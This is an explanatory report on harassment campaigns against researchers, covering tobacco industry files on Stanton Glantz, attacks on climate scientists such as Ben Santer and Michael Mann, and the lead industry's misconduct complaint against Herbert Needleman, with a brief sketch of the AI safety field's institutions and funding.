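# Harassment campaigns against scientists, and what AI safety researchers can expect

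## What is a harassment campaign against scientists, and how does one work?

A harassment campaign against scientists is a series of linked actions meant to silence, discredit or exhaust researchers rather than correct their work. Such campaigns usually follow a finding that threatens somebody's income, authority or cause. The best-documented examples come from the tobacco industry, whose internal files became public in the 1990s, but researchers have described similar treatment by drug makers, food companies, surgeons, state officials and activists. The methods include newspaper advertisements, complaints to deans, demands for documents, lawsuits, attacks on research funding and, in extreme cases, violence.

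Abusive emails, savage peer reviews and political opposition become parts of a harassment campaign when somebody links them in order to stop a researcher. An isolated abusive email, however vile, is not a campaign. A savage peer review on its own attacks the finding, and the author can answer the criticism or repair the work. A legislator who argues and votes against funding a line of research because they believe public money should not pay for it is expressing ordinary political disagreement, in which the researcher may lose the argument. Aims are hard to observe, so telling a campaign from scrutiny requires separate tests. Scrutiny is criticism or investigation, however unwelcome, aimed at the truth of a finding or the conduct behind it.

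### Who runs them

Companies appear most often in the literature, usually with allies, some of whom hold public office. In its account of a panel on attacks against environmental scientists, the International Science Council (2023) noted that governments often have stakes in industries such as logging, mining and fossil fuels, and take research that criticises them as a challenge to their own authority. In North Carolina in the 1990s, the biologist JoAnn Burkholder linked diseased fish to farm drainage. A state toxicologist wrote a memo calling her "not normal by any standard", somebody leaked it to the press, and the head of the state's environment department eventually apologised in public. *Big business is watching you* (Cornwell, 1998) reports that she also received death threats by telephone.

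Advocacy groups can be just as persistent. Greg Simon, a medical researcher in Seattle, cast doubt on the immune tests that some laboratories used for "multiple chemical sensitivity", a condition that patients attribute to everyday chemicals. According to the physician Richard Deyo in *Hope or Hype*, testing laboratories, advocacy organisations and plaintiffs' lawyers then accused Simon of fraud and conspiracy. Five inquiries over 13 months found no basis for an investigation, but the accusations continued.

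Some scientists make the same complaint about public health activists. The commentary *Warning* reports that when the journal *Epidemiologic Perspectives & Innovations* asked for cases of organised interests abusing epidemiology, every previously unpublished case it received concerned anti-tobacco activists. Nearly all the industry cases submitted had already been published. In *Defending legitimate epidemiologic research*, the epidemiologist James Enstrom accuses the tobacco researcher Stanton Glantz of a years-long campaign to discredit him over a paper on secondhand smoke. Glantz and other critics objected to the paper's tobacco industry funding and its method. Glantz was also the target of the best-documented industry campaign.

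### The points of pressure

Most campaigns attack their targets' reputations first. *Intimidation against advocates and researchers in the tobacco, alcohol and ultra-processed food spaces* (Evans-Reeves, Matthes and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 64 sources, half of which described public discrediting. Opponents called researchers and advocates "zealots", "food fascists" and "health jihadists", or said that they lacked the skills for the job or lived off the taxpayer. Attackers also use guilt by association, discrediting a whole group through the acts or views of one person linked to it.

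The critic often has no visible stake in the dispute. In March 1995 Bruce Psaty of the University of Washington reported that patients on calcium channel blockers, a heavily marketed class of blood pressure drugs, had more heart attacks than patients on older and cheaper drugs. A prominent expert sent doctors across the country a letter attacking the work. Bayer, which made one of the calcium channel blockers, had sponsored the letter, but this became clear only later, according to Deyo's *Bruce Psaty and the risks of calcium channel blockers*. Later studies, including pooled results from randomised trials, supported Psaty's finding.

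A records request is a demand for the documents of a public body, such as a state university, under freedom of information law. These requests can be broad. In Psaty's case, Pfizer, another manufacturer, had an obvious reason to want the data behind a finding about its product. Its attorneys asked for "all records, reports, data, analyses, correspondence" on the study, including the data on each individual subject and the minutes of ethics committees. Answering such a request takes people away from research, and attackers can use the released documents in their next attack.

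A subpoena is a legal order to hand over documents or testify. It can reach private institutions, which most records laws don't cover, and people who are not parties to the lawsuit. Compulsory disclosure burdens even the side that wins. A smokers' group sued the University of California in 1997. The court threw the case out within five months, but staff still spent substantial time resisting demands for evidence and giving sworn testimony, according to *Tobacco Industry Efforts to Undermine Policy-Relevant Research* (Landman and Glantz, 2009).

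A SLAPP, short for "strategic lawsuit against public participation", is a lawsuit meant mainly to burden a critic with costs. It can do this even if the plaintiff loses, so some jurisdictions have anti-SLAPP laws that let courts dismiss such suits early. Whether a suit is a SLAPP depends on the plaintiff's motive, which plaintiffs rarely disclose. In one Indian case that Evans-Reeves and colleagues list, the soft drink industry took an advocacy group to court over a report of pesticides in its drinks, then dropped the case because it "won't improve our brand image", a reason unrelated to whether the report was true.

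Secondary targeting is pressure on people or organizations that the target depends on, such as an employer, funder, insurer or landlord. Alcohol researchers quoted in *The ubiquitous experience of alcohol industry involvement in science* said industry figures had contacted their universities and funders. "We were essentially audited," one recalled. An outside expert reviewed everything the group had produced and found nothing that invalidated it, but the group's work slowed down.

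Doxxing is publishing someone's private details, such as a home address, so that others can reach them. In Indonesia, leading tobacco control advocates appeared on "wanted" posters, and someone threatened one of them at home, in front of his children, and told him to leave the country. Evans-Reeves and colleagues do not report how the attacker found the house, but publishing an address makes this kind of threat possible. Other researchers received anonymous calls from people who claimed to be following their children home from school.

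All these tactics can produce a chilling effect, in which people avoid lawful research or speech because they fear the consequences. One academic in the same review said co-authors had taken their names off papers for fear of a lawsuit.

### The tobacco files and the attack on Stanton Glantz

Tobacco deserves the closest look because outsiders can read what the companies wrote to each other. In 1994 somebody leaked a few thousand internal documents to a tobacco control researcher, and in 1998 millions more came out under a settlement with the attorneys general of 46 states (Smith and McDaniel, 2016, *The Policy Dystopia Model*). Landman and Glantz searched the archive in 2006 and found about 500 documents on the industry's dealings with Glantz, a professor at the University of California, San Francisco. They acknowledge that Glantz's role as both author and subject leaves them open to a charge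 of bias.

The dispute began in May 1990, when Glantz and William Parmley estimated that secondhand smoke killed about 53,000 nonsmokers a year. The *New York Times* covered the estimate but did not print a protest from the Tobacco Institute, the industry's lobbying arm. Several scientists then wrote to the paper to complain, without disclosing that they belonged to the Institute's secret Scientific Witness Program. After the journal *Circulation* published the research in 1991, it printed three critical letters. The industry had generated all three, and only one disclosed the connection. Another consultant received $3,867 for a letter that *Circulation* rejected. After 1991, the companies mostly stopped criticising Glantz in their own names.

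In 1994 the National Cancer Institute (NCI), the US government's cancer research agency, awarded Glantz $598,686 over three years to study how advocacy affects tobacco policy. One of the five project areas compared tobacco companies' contributions to state legislators with how those legislators behaved on tobacco issues. Philip Morris staff responded by drafting "Action Plan: Scientists", in which Glantz was the only researcher they named. They proposed sending critical letters to journals, running advertisements that would be "extremely embarrassing" to scientists, writing to a scientist's dean or department head, and approaching friendly members of Congress who controlled budgets. They wanted "credible third parties" to do as much of this as possible, to keep the company's own profile low.

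Early in the campaign, in late 1994, a researcher for the American Smokers Alliance, a group that Philip Morris had helped to start and fund, used the federal Freedom of Information Act to get information about the grant from the NCI. She passed it to a public relations firm, which passed it to R.J. Reynolds, another tobacco company. In February 1995 a second Alliance researcher circulated a report that called the grant a "witch hunt" at taxpayers' expense. Landman and Glantz do not show that the second researcher used the released information.

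Advertising then brought the report's theme, misuse of cancer money, to Congress. On March 14 the "130/10 Club" bought space in the *Washington Times* to attack the grant. The club was supposedly a group of citizens who gave $10 a month to expose government waste, and the Alliance's president ran it. It asked readers to clip the advertisement, add a personal note and mail it to their representative. Four weeks later the same newspaper published a critical article on the grant, quoting a spokesman for John Porter, the Illinois Republican whose subcommittee set the NCI's budget. The next day Senator Wendell Ford of Kentucky asked the health secretary, Donna Shalala, to stop any remaining funding. Shalala defended the grant. The Alliance reprinted the article in its newsletter, boasting in the headline that its letters and ads "Ignite Federal Action on NCI".

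In July a public television programme spent its whole half hour on the grant. Philip Morris had donated $630,000 to support the programme between 1993 and 1995. Also in July, the House Appropriations Committee said in a report that research on legislators' contributions and votes did not belong in the NCI's portfolio, though it said it was not judging the proposal's merits. On August 4 the House passed the spending bill, and the accompanying report withheld the money. Within days Philip Morris staff were asking each other who was "the industry's horse in the Senate".

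In a later memo, from 1998, Philip Morris staff explained why the company wanted many people to repeat the same message. They ranked the people who influence a member of Congress, with unprompted constituents at the top and lobbyists at the bottom, and reasoned that a claim gains credibility as it "echoes" through the ranks. A member can easily discount a lobbyist's complaint about a grant, but the same complaint looks like public opinion when it comes in a constituent's handwritten letter after a newspaper article.

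Glantz learned of the threat to the grant only because a staff member's sister was an intern for a member of the House subcommittee. Health charities protested, as did 29 prominent physicians and academics, including the former surgeon general C. Everett Koop. In April 1996 the NCI's director told Porter's subcommittee that the agency had stopped paying for the part on campaign contributions. The money went to the grant's other aims, and the American Cancer Society gave Glantz $74,000 to finish the work on campaign contributions.

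The next attack targeted a 1994 study in which Glantz and Lisa Smith found that restaurant smoking bans made no significant difference to revenues. In 1997 the National Smokers Alliance, a separate group that a public relations firm had created for Philip Morris, paid an economist $10,000 to review the study. The economist called its conclusions unwarranted. The Alliance presented the review at a press conference rather than submitting it to a journal. Its president, Thomas Humber, cited the review in a suggestion to the president of the University of California that Glantz and Smith return public money. Humber also complained to the editor of the journal that had published the study, and the Alliance petitioned a federal agency to cancel Glantz's consulting contract. The editor sent the critique to peer reviewers and then rejected it in print as "scientifically inadmissible manipulations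 of data". Glantz and Smith published minor corrections that did not change their conclusions.

Humber had meanwhile invited Alliance members to join a new body, Californians for Scientific Integrity, promising that they would not have to write letters, attend meetings or pay anything. On July 1 that group brought the suit against the university, alleging that Glantz had intentionally misrepresented the data. The court dismissed the suit in November because it had no legal basis, and two appeals failed.

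The files document some links in this chain better than others. Invoices show that the industry paid for scientific letters. Memos show lobbyists for Philip Morris and R.J. Reynolds working together on the spending bill, and a 1995 outline describes a multi-company "Appropriations Working Group" that had the grant among its targets. Humber's own letters connect the Alliance to the lawsuit. But Landman and Glantz cite no document in which Philip Morris orders the March advertisement, and a company representative denied any involvement to *USA Today*. They infer that the company carried out the Action Plan because later events match its items so closely. However, some of the matches they include are letters sent to journals in 1991 and 1992, before the plan was written, since it mentions the Republican takeover of Congress in November 1994. Those letters are evidence of an existing practice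 that the plan's drafters wrote down. The memos also show that industry lobbyists had assurances from Porter's office, but not whether he would have opposed the grant without their lobbying.

### Two published accounts of the tactics

*The messenger under attack* (Deyo, Psaty and colleagues, *New England Journal of Medicine*, 1997) generalises from Psaty's case, Simon's case and a fight over back pain. In the back pain case, a federal research agency had sponsored reviews and guidelines that favoured non-surgical treatment for most acute problems. A spine surgeons' society organised a letter-writing campaign, an advocacy group whose founder sat on the society's board called for the agency's abolition, and a maker of surgical screws sought an injunction to block the guidelines. The House voted to give the agency no money for 1996. The Senate restored funding, but the agency lost a quarter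 of its budget and stopped writing guidelines.

*Shooting the Messenger*, an article on a similar dispute over attention deficit disorder, summarises the pattern Deyo and colleagues found in such cases, in which people with a financial interest in a treatment or diagnosis respond to unwelcome results with misconduct charges, media attacks, and administrative and legal assaults. In one case, a trial lawyer sponsored a workshop that promoted misconduct allegations as a way to attack inconvenient findings. Psaty and Simon co-wrote Deyo's 1997 article, so it has the same strength and weakness as Glantz's account.

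*The Disinformation Playbook* (2017), by the Union of Concerned Scientists, a US science advocacy group, lists five tactics that companies use: funding fake studies, intimidating and silencing scientists, manufacturing doubt, buying credibility and manipulating federal policy. Only the second is harassment, and the group calls it "The Blitz". Its example, according to Scientific American's *The Disinformation Playbook on Steroids, Trump Style*, is the lead industry's treatment of Herb Needleman, a Pittsburgh paediatrician who documented what lead does to children.

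The 1997 account is the better guide to who might attack, since it includes patient groups, professional societies and lawyers, whom a corporate playbook leaves out. The Union's list better explains why an attack on one scientist so often comes with commissioned critiques and new citizens' groups, as it did for Glantz. However, the word "playbook" suggests that companies share a script, which similar tactics in two industries do not establish. The companies may share advisers, copy what they have seen work, or arrive at the obvious moves independently.

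### Where coordination is proven

Evans-Reeves and colleagues recorded whom their sources held responsible for each kind of intimidation. Their counts measure how often a tactic appears in the literature, not how often it happens.

| Tactic | Sources (of 64) | Who was behind it |
|---|---|---|
| Public discrediting | 32 | Mostly third parties with industry links; sometimes companies in their own names |
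| Legal threats and lawsuits | 14 | Companies and their third parties |
| Surveillance | 10 | Companies and their agents in US and Swiss cases; unknown in Latin America |
| Complaints to authorities | 9 | Companies, groups they fund, politicians with industry links |
| Records requests | 8 | Companies, lawyers, front groups, lobbyists, consultants |
| Complaints to the target or its organisation | 6 | Mostly industry bodies and groups with industry money |
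| Threats or acts of violence | 6 | Unknown |
| Bribery | 3 | Unknown |
| Cyberattacks | 2 | Unknown |
| Burglary | 1 | Unknown |

Evidence of who was responsible is weaker for more serious acts. In Nigeria in 2012, after a leading tobacco control advocate had criticised the industry in the media, gunmen invaded his home, threatened him and his children, and killed two men. Nobody has established who sent them. The timing fits a reprisal, but it is the only evidence of one, so it would be wrong to count the killings as part of an industry campaign.

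When researchers have proved that a campaign was coordinated, the evidence has usually come from inside it. Litigation and a leak made the tobacco industry's internal files public. *Alcohol industry involvement in science* describes how a whistleblower revealed that the Portman Group, a British alcohol industry body, had offered five academics large fees for anonymous critiques of a World Health Organization book on alcohol policy. In New Zealand, health researchers and advocates brought a defamation case in which a consultant admitted that his attacks on them were untrue and that industry had paid for them. Without inside evidence, a target sees only a run of hostile letters, requests and articles from people who appear unconnected, and in some cases they are.

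### The AI safety field

AI safety, a much younger field than tobacco research, covers research and policy work on preventing serious harm from advanced AI systems. Some of its researchers test AI models for dangerous abilities, such as helping to build weapons or break into computers. Others look for ways to make models do what their developers intend, study what happens inside them, or draft rules for governments. They work at AI companies, universities, public bodies such as the UK's AI Security Institute, and small nonprofits. Some of the nonprofits are third-party evaluators, such as METR, which test models or review a developer's safety claims. Companies and governments pay for their own teams, while the nonprofits depend heavily on a few wealthy donors. Many of those donors, and a good part of the staff, have ties to effective altruism, a movement that uses evidence and reason to try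 to do the most good. The best-known funder is Coefficient Giving (called Open Philanthropy until late 2025), whose money comes mainly from the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna.

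## What happened to climate scientists?

Climate scientists have faced many of the tactics that tobacco companies used, but elected officials have played a larger part. Judges, members of parliament and a national academy investigated several of the cases, so the history depends less on the scientists' accounts. Some of those investigators also found fault with the scientists.

### Ben Santer and the 1996 report

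The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) is the United Nations body that sums up climate research for governments. In its second major report, published in June 1996, the panel concluded for the first time that the evidence, on balance, suggested "a discernible human influence on global climate". Ben Santer, of Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory in California, was the lead author of chapter 8, which set out the evidence. Climate negotiators were about to meet in Geneva, and there were rumours that the United States would drop its opposition to binding limits on emissions.

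The Global Climate Coalition, a lobby group for oil, mining, car and electricity companies, led the attack. It compared an October 1995 draft of the chapter with the published text. Santer had revised the chapter after governments accepted it at a meeting in Madrid that November, and several sentences about uncertainty were missing from the published version. The coalition called this "scientific cleansing" in a nine-page memo. *Energy Daily*, a trade paper, repeated the charge in May. On June 12 Frederick Seitz, a physicist and former president of the National Academy of Sciences, wrote in the *Wall Street Journal* that he had never witnessed "a more disturbing corruption of the peer-review process". Seitz chaired a conservative think tank and had once worked for the tobacco industry, according to the Climate Science Legal Defense Fund's *Perspectives of Scientists Who Become Targets*. He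 had not been in Madrid and did not contact Santer before publishing.

Donald Rheem, a coalition spokesman, made a milder complaint to the magazine *Physics Today*. He said the coalition did not oppose the report's conclusions, but objected that the changes made the human influence "appear to be more certain than it is".

Santer and 40 colleagues replied that the panel's procedures required authors to respond to comments, including those from governments in Madrid, and that about a fifth of the chapter still dealt with uncertainty. The *Journal* printed their letter without the 40 names. It also cut more than half of a supporting letter from the panel's chairmen, including the part that explained how the review worked. Two scientific organisations, the American Meteorological Society and UCAR, defended Santer in *An open letter to Ben Santer* (1996), where readers could compare the original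 letters with the cuts.

Santer's attackers presented a real gap in the panel's procedures as fraud. Edwards and Schneider (1997), in *The 1995 IPCC Report*, found that the written rules neither allowed nor prohibited changes after governments had accepted a chapter. They still concluded that Santer had done what everyone expected, since a co-chairman had authorised the changes and no member government backed the complaint. Schneider had sided with Santer by signing his letter, which makes their admission of a gap more believable. *Nature*'s editors thought the coalition's analysis was politically motivated and generally false, but added that the edits might have produced "a subtle shift" towards the report's conclusions.

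Dana Rohrabacher, a Republican congressman from California, then wrote to the Department of Energy, which funded Santer's research. He asked where the money had come from and who had authorised Santer to work on the report. The inquiry found no misconduct, according to the Climate Science Legal Defense Fund.

The campaign failed to change policy. Five weeks after Seitz's article, the United States announced that it would support a binding emissions target, and its negotiator quoted the report at length. According to the online archive Climate Files, the coalition's chairman later asked Santer to republish the chapter, citing the administration's reliance on it. But Santer spent most of a summer answering the charges instead of doing research. In later years somebody left a dead rat on his doorstep, and he received threatening emails, some of which went to the FBI. The fund does not say who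 was responsible.

### Joe Barton's letters

In the late 1990s Michael Mann, Raymond Bradley and Malcolm Hughes estimated the temperatures of the past thousand years from tree rings, ice cores and other natural records. Their graph, known as the "hockey stick", stays fairly level for centuries and then climbs steeply. The IPCC featured it in 2001. On June 23, 2005, Representative Joe Barton, the Texas Republican who chaired the House Energy and Commerce Committee, and Ed Whitfield, a subcommittee chairman, wrote to all three scientists. They also wrote to the heads of the IPCC and the National Science Foundation, which funds much American research.

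Barton and Whitfield gave reasons that a fair-minded critic could share. Other researchers had questioned the graph in peer-reviewed journals and complained that they could not get everything they needed to repeat the work. Mann had also been a lead author of the IPCC chapter that assessed Mann's own studies. But the demands went much further than the graph. According to the text that Ebell (2005), in *Letters from Barton and Whitfield, Energy and Commerce Committee*, circulated the next day, they asked Mann for:

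- all financial support for his research, private and public
- the location of the data behind every study he had published
- the exact computer code for the disputed results
- every request for data that he and his co-authors had received, and how they had answered.

Mann had less than three weeks to reply. Hughes (2005) wrote back that the committee wanted details of his entire career, much of which had "little if any bearing on the topic of global warming".

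The sharpest objection came from a fellow Republican, Sherwood Boehlert, who chaired the House Science Committee. He wrote to Barton that the purpose seemed to be "to intimidate scientists rather than to learn from them". AIP's *Unprecedented* (2005) quotes the letter at length. Boehlert said that Congress could hold balanced hearings or ask the National Academy of Sciences for a review, and that the National Science Foundation had already rejected the charge that Mann was refusing to share data. Waxman (2005), a Democrat on Barton's committee, asked Barton to withdraw his letters and pointed out that he had not held a single hearing on global warming in eleven years of chairing the committee and its energy subcommittee.

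Congress asked the Academy's research arm for a review. According to the National Academies' *'High Confidence' That Planet Is Warmest in 400 Years* (2006), the reviewers were highly confident that recent decades were the warmest in four centuries. They called Mann's claim about the whole millennium "plausible", but had less confidence in it for the years before 1600, and less still in his conclusions about the 1990s and 1998. They also said that better access to data would increase confidence in such work. Mongabay's *War of words over new climate change report, ‘hockey stick’ model* (2006) reports that three statisticians wrote a separate, critical study for the House, and that Mann answered it by citing the Academy's findings. Mann testified at a hearing Barton held that July.

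The critics therefore got a serious answer to their scientific questions, with support for some of their points. A list of everyone who had ever funded the three men did not help answer those questions.

### The East Anglia emails

In November 2009 an unknown intruder copied more than 1,000 emails and 3,000 other documents from a server at the Climatic Research Unit of the University of East Anglia in England. The unit, which had only three full-time academics, compiled one of the main records of global temperature. On November 17 somebody posted a link to the files on a climate-sceptic blog, describing them as "a random selection of correspondence, code, and documents". Within days newspapers around the world were covering the story, just before a major climate summit in Copenhagen.

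Most of the emails were about data analysis, conferences and other routine matters. The controversy was about a handful of them, especially those to or from the unit's director, Phil Jones, and about two phrases, "trick" and "hide the decline". Jones had used both phrases when describing a graph for a 1999 World Meteorological Organization report. The graph joined temperature estimates from tree rings to thermometer readings. Estimates from some tree rings fall after about 1960, while thermometer readings rise. Researchers had discussed this problem, which they call "divergence", in published papers. The "decline" was the fall in the tree-ring estimates, and the "trick" was a way of keeping it off the graph. Anyone who saw only the phrases could easily think that Jones was hiding a fall in the Earth's temperature.

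The House of Commons Science and Technology Committee investigated first. Its report, *The disclosure of climate data from the Climatic Research Unit* (2010), concluded that the phrases were colloquial and not part of a systematic attempt to mislead. It also found no evidence that Jones had tried to subvert peer review.

The university commissioned two further inquiries, one into the unit's science and one into its conduct. Russell, Boulton and colleagues (2010) examined the conduct in *The Independent Climate Change E-mails Review*. They showed that any independent researcher could get the temperature data from public sources and calculate the trend, and that the result held for different selections of weather stations. They concluded that the scientists' "rigour and honesty" were not in doubt. However, the most notorious phrase in the emails did point to a fault, though a much smaller one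 than fabrication. The review found the 1999 graph misleading because Jones had not clearly explained what he had done to the data.

Both groups criticized the unit more strongly for how it handled records requests. Britain's Freedom of Information Act had given the public a right to documents held by universities since January 2005. That February, Jones wrote that if two critics ever heard of the act, "I think I'll delete the file rather than send to anyone". In May 2008 he forwarded colleagues a records request for emails about an IPCC report, and twenty days later he asked one of them to delete emails about that report. By December 2008 the requests were "in double figures", and Jones described how he had persuaded university staff to resist the requests by showing them a website that the critics used.

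The members of parliament sympathised with Jones for having to answer people who he believed only wanted to undermine his work. But they saw signs of "a culture of non-disclosure" and put much of the blame on the university for supporting it. Russell and colleagues found evidence that someone might have deleted emails to make them unavailable for later requests. They also wrote that the unit "helped create the conditions for this campaign by being unhelpful", as quoted in Times Higher Education's *Opacity of UEA’s actions contributed to Climategate scandal, says Russell report* (2010). The university replied that foreign weather services had supplied some of the data on condition that the unit did not share it, and that data from about 90% of the stations was available elsewhere.

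The UK's information regulator handled the matter badly. In January 2010 the deputy information commissioner, Graham Smith, told the press that the university had not dealt with one critic's requests as the act required. He said that destroying records to prevent their disclosure is an offence, but that the six-month limit for prosecution had passed. The university protested that it had learned of this from a journalist. A week later the regulator acknowledged that it had issued no formal decision and had not yet put any alleged breach to the university, though it still thought the elements of an offence might be present. In March it said that it was not investigating the possible offence. The members of parliament thought it unsatisfactory to leave such a serious accusation unresolved, and they were right, because without a verdict Jones and the university could neither appeal nor show that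 they had been cleared.

Sceptics did not accept the inquiries. Montford's *Climategate Inquiries* criticised all three and argued that the authorities had failed to establish the full facts. There are some grounds for doubt, because the university had chosen the leaders of two of the inquiries, and the parliamentary committee, short of time before an election, heard witnesses on only one day. These weaknesses matter much more for judgements about motive, where readers have to trust the investigators, than for the temperature record, which anyone can recalculate.

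Jones stepped aside as director in December 2009 and returned to a comparable post the following July, according to The Washington Times (2010). Santer, who did his doctorate at the unit, spent much of that period giving evidence to inquiries and defending his former colleagues. In *Prof Ben Santer*, a January 2026 Carbon Brief interview, he said the human toll "hasn't really been revealed".

### Two legal fights over Mann's emails

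Mann taught at the University of Virginia from 1999 to 2005. In April 2010 the state's attorney general, Ken Cuccinelli, sought his records from the university with a civil investigative demand, which resembles a subpoena but comes from a prosecutor rather than a court. Cuccinelli said he was investigating whether Mann had broken Virginia's Fraud Against Taxpayers Act in obtaining five research grants. Four were federal, and the university had paid for the fifth. The demand covered Mann's correspondence with other scientists as well as his grant papers.

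The university at first seemed inclined to comply. The ACLU of Virginia and the American Association of University Professors (AAUP) urged it to fight, and it went to court, according to the ACLU's *Virginia Supreme Court Rejects AG's Demand*. A judge set the demand aside because Cuccinelli had not stated what Mann was supposed to have done, but left the attorney general free to try again.

In March 2012 the state's supreme court ended the matter on a different ground. The fraud act let the attorney general send demands to any "person", including corporations, and Cuccinelli's lawyers argued that the university was legally a corporation. Millette (2012), writing for the majority in *Cuccinelli v. Rector and Visitors of University of Virginia*, explained that general laws do not bind state agencies unless the legislature clearly says so, and that a state university is a state agency. The judges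 did not address academic freedom or whether Cuccinelli had any evidence of fraud. A private research institute could not have used this defence, because the act's definition of "person" covers private organisations and individuals.

Meanwhile, in 2011, the American Tradition Institute, a group that opposed climate regulation, and a state legislator had filed a records request for Mann's emails. The university released about 1,000 documents and withheld another 12,000, according to *Virginia Supreme Court*, from IRE, an association of investigative journalists. The institute sued. Mann, who by then worked in Pennsylvania, joined the case because he thought the university was not doing enough to protect his privacy and academic freedom.

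This time the dispute was about the word "proprietary". Virginia's records law let public universities withhold unpublished proprietary research, and the institute argued that this covered only material with commercial value. In April 2014 the state's supreme court unanimously sided with the university. The judges reasoned that the legislature had not meant to put public universities at a disadvantage to private ones, and that competitive harm was "not limited to financial matters". AAUP's *The American Tradition Institute v. Rector & Visitors* quotes them listing damage to recruitment and "impairment of free thought and expression" among the harms the exemption was meant to prevent. They also let the university charge requesters a reasonable fee for reviewing records, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Virginia Supreme Court Unanimously Supports Academic Freedom at the University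 of Virginia*.

Some critics of the ruling were not hostile to climate science. The Reporters Committee, which defends press freedom, filed a brief against a lower court's definition of "proprietary". According to the committee's *The American Tradition Institute v. University of Virginia*, the definition was so broad that it could have exempted any document in a government agency's possession. The committee's concern was reasonable, since reporters use the same public records laws to expose misconduct.

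Together, the two disputes lasted four years. Mann kept most of the emails private, but the 2014 ruling interprets one state's law, and the 2012 ruling protects state agencies rather than scientists.

### The Heartland billboard

In May 2012 the Heartland Institute, a think tank that rejects mainstream climate science, put up a digital billboard near Chicago. It showed Ted Kaczynski, the "Unabomber", whose homemade bombs had killed three people, and compared people who believe in global warming to him. The institute took the billboard down after 24 hours. Its president, Joseph Bast, called it an "experiment" meant to "turn the tables" on climate advocates, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Heartland Institute's digital billboards make bombastic comparisons*.

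Unusually, most of the harm fell on the attacker, the Heartland Institute. The drinks company Diageo and the insurer State Farm withdrew their support. So did an association of Bermuda insurers that had given $125,000 over two years, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Unabomber billboard continues to hurt Heartland Institute* (2012). The article named three more insurance companies that were reportedly leaving. Insurers were odd allies for Heartland because they pay for storm and flood damage.

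Estimates of the damage vary widely:

| Estimate of lost donations | What it covers |
|---|---|
| $180,000 | Diageo, State Farm and General Motors, for 2012 |
| $825,000 | Expected donations, by *The Economist*'s estimate |
| $1.3 million | The highest estimate, from an unnamed source |

The lowest figure comes from Mongabay's *Heartland Institute losing major corporate sponsors after comparing climate change advocates* (2012) and includes General Motors, which had left before the billboard went up. The other two appear in *Heartland Institute releases new fake science report, shoots self in foot*, by NRDC, an environmental group that opposes Heartland. Goldenberg (2012) reported in *Heartland Institute In Financial Crisis After Billboard Controversy* that Bast admitted the campaign had been costly but also blamed his own weakness in financial management. By then the institute was struggling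 to pay its staff.

### The Trump administrations

The federal government has since put far more pressure on American climate science than Barton or Cuccinelli did. Much of this pressure comes from policies, such as closing a programme or leaving a treaty, that may do enormous harm to research but don't single out a scientist for an unwelcome result. In his interview with Carbon Brief, Santer describes both these policies and the targeting of individual scientists, speaking as someone who has lost funding and strongly opposes the administration.

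Santer's clearest example of individual targeting comes from Donald Trump's first term. Scott Pruitt, Trump's nominee to run the Environmental Protection Agency, told the Senate that satellites showed no significant warming since 1998. In 2017 Santer and colleagues published a paper showing he was wrong. By Santer's account, the Department of Energy complained to the director of his laboratory, who warned Santer that the administration could cut his funding and the laboratory's. It later cut the funding for his group's work on the causes of climate change. Santer reduced his own paid hours so that younger colleagues could carry on.

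Santer believes the cut resulted directly from the paper. The reported complaint makes that plausible, but the interview contains no response from the department, and an administration hostile to climate research might have cut the money anyway.

The measures of 2025 were much broader. Santer says that the second Trump administration fired thousands of employees, withheld research grants and cancelled the lease of NASA's Goddard Institute for Space Studies, a leading climate modelling centre. Many of those fired were on probation, a status that does not depend on what they had published. In January 2026 the administration also announced that the United States would leave the IPCC and the UN climate treaty. On this evidence the dismissals and withdrawals were policy rather than attacks on individual scientists, though Santer sees them as part of "a systematic attempt to dismantle climate science".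 The distinction may not matter to a scientist who loses a job, but it affects the remedy, because a lawyer who can defend one researcher's emails cannot restore a cancelled satellite programme.

A Department of Energy review of climate science, published in July 2025, is harder to classify. Five well-known sceptics wrote it, and it came out on the day the Environmental Protection Agency announced plans to repeal its 2009 finding that greenhouse gases endanger health. Santer says the review cited a 2023 paper of his as having found no human "fingerprint" on the climate, when the paper had reported the strongest evidence yet of one. If he is right, the government misrepresented a named scientist's work to support a policy. But a bad official report is not harassment unless somebody also uses it to go after the people it misquotes. Santer was able to respond publicly, and the National Academy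 of Sciences reaffirmed the mainstream findings in its own study.

Congress had not settled the research budget by late 2026. Senators, unlike the House, proposed modest increases for science at NASA and the National Science Foundation, according to AIP. Santer had already decided to leave the United States. He told Carbon Brief that his work had become too difficult to do there, though he also had personal reasons for moving. He was going to Britain on a five-year visa to join the Climatic Research Unit at the University of East Anglia.

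## What happened to public health researchers and officials?

Public health researchers in the United States have faced much the same pressures as climate scientists, but their opponents were better at cutting off funding. In the mid-1990s Congress cut the budgets of two federal agencies whose work had angered spine surgeons and the gun lobby. During the COVID-19 pandemic, strangers began to threaten health officials at home, and in August 2025 a gunman attacked the headquarters of the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the national public health agency.

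### Herbert Needleman and the lead industry

Needleman suspected that lead harmed children in amounts too small to cause obvious poisoning. Lead builds up in teeth, so he collected discarded baby teeth to measure past exposure. In 1979 he reported that children with more lead in their teeth scored lower on tests of intelligence, speech and language. Petrol still contained lead, so his findings threatened a large industry.

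For some years the dispute was about the science. A lead and zinc trade group asked Needleman for his data, and he declined. In 1981 the psychologist Claire Ernhart published a paper criticizing his study, and the next year she testified to the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) that it was flawed. The agency reviewed the criticisms and the original work and confirmed the findings in 1986, according to Liza Gross's admiring profile of Needleman, published alongside Needleman (2008), *The Case of Deborah Rice*.

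In 1991 Ernhart and another psychologist accused Needleman of scientific misconduct in a complaint to the research integrity office of the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main federal funder of medical research. Both had given expert testimony for makers of leaded petrol additives, and the attorney who filed the complaint worked for a firm with links to the largest of them. The complaint put Needleman's job and future grants at risk, as well as his conclusions. The accusers later wrote in the journal *Ethics & Behavior* that they had acted as whistleblowers.

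The University of Pittsburgh at first refused Needleman's request for an open hearing. It agreed after he went to federal court, the faculty assembly voted unanimously for openness, and 400 outside scientists wrote in support. After a two-day hearing and months of deliberation, the university's committee unanimously found no evidence of misconduct. Needleman had cleared his name within about a year of the complaint, but by then he had been defending the study for more than a decade. Regulators had acted before the verdict, and average blood lead levels among American children fell by an estimated 78% between 1976 and 1991.

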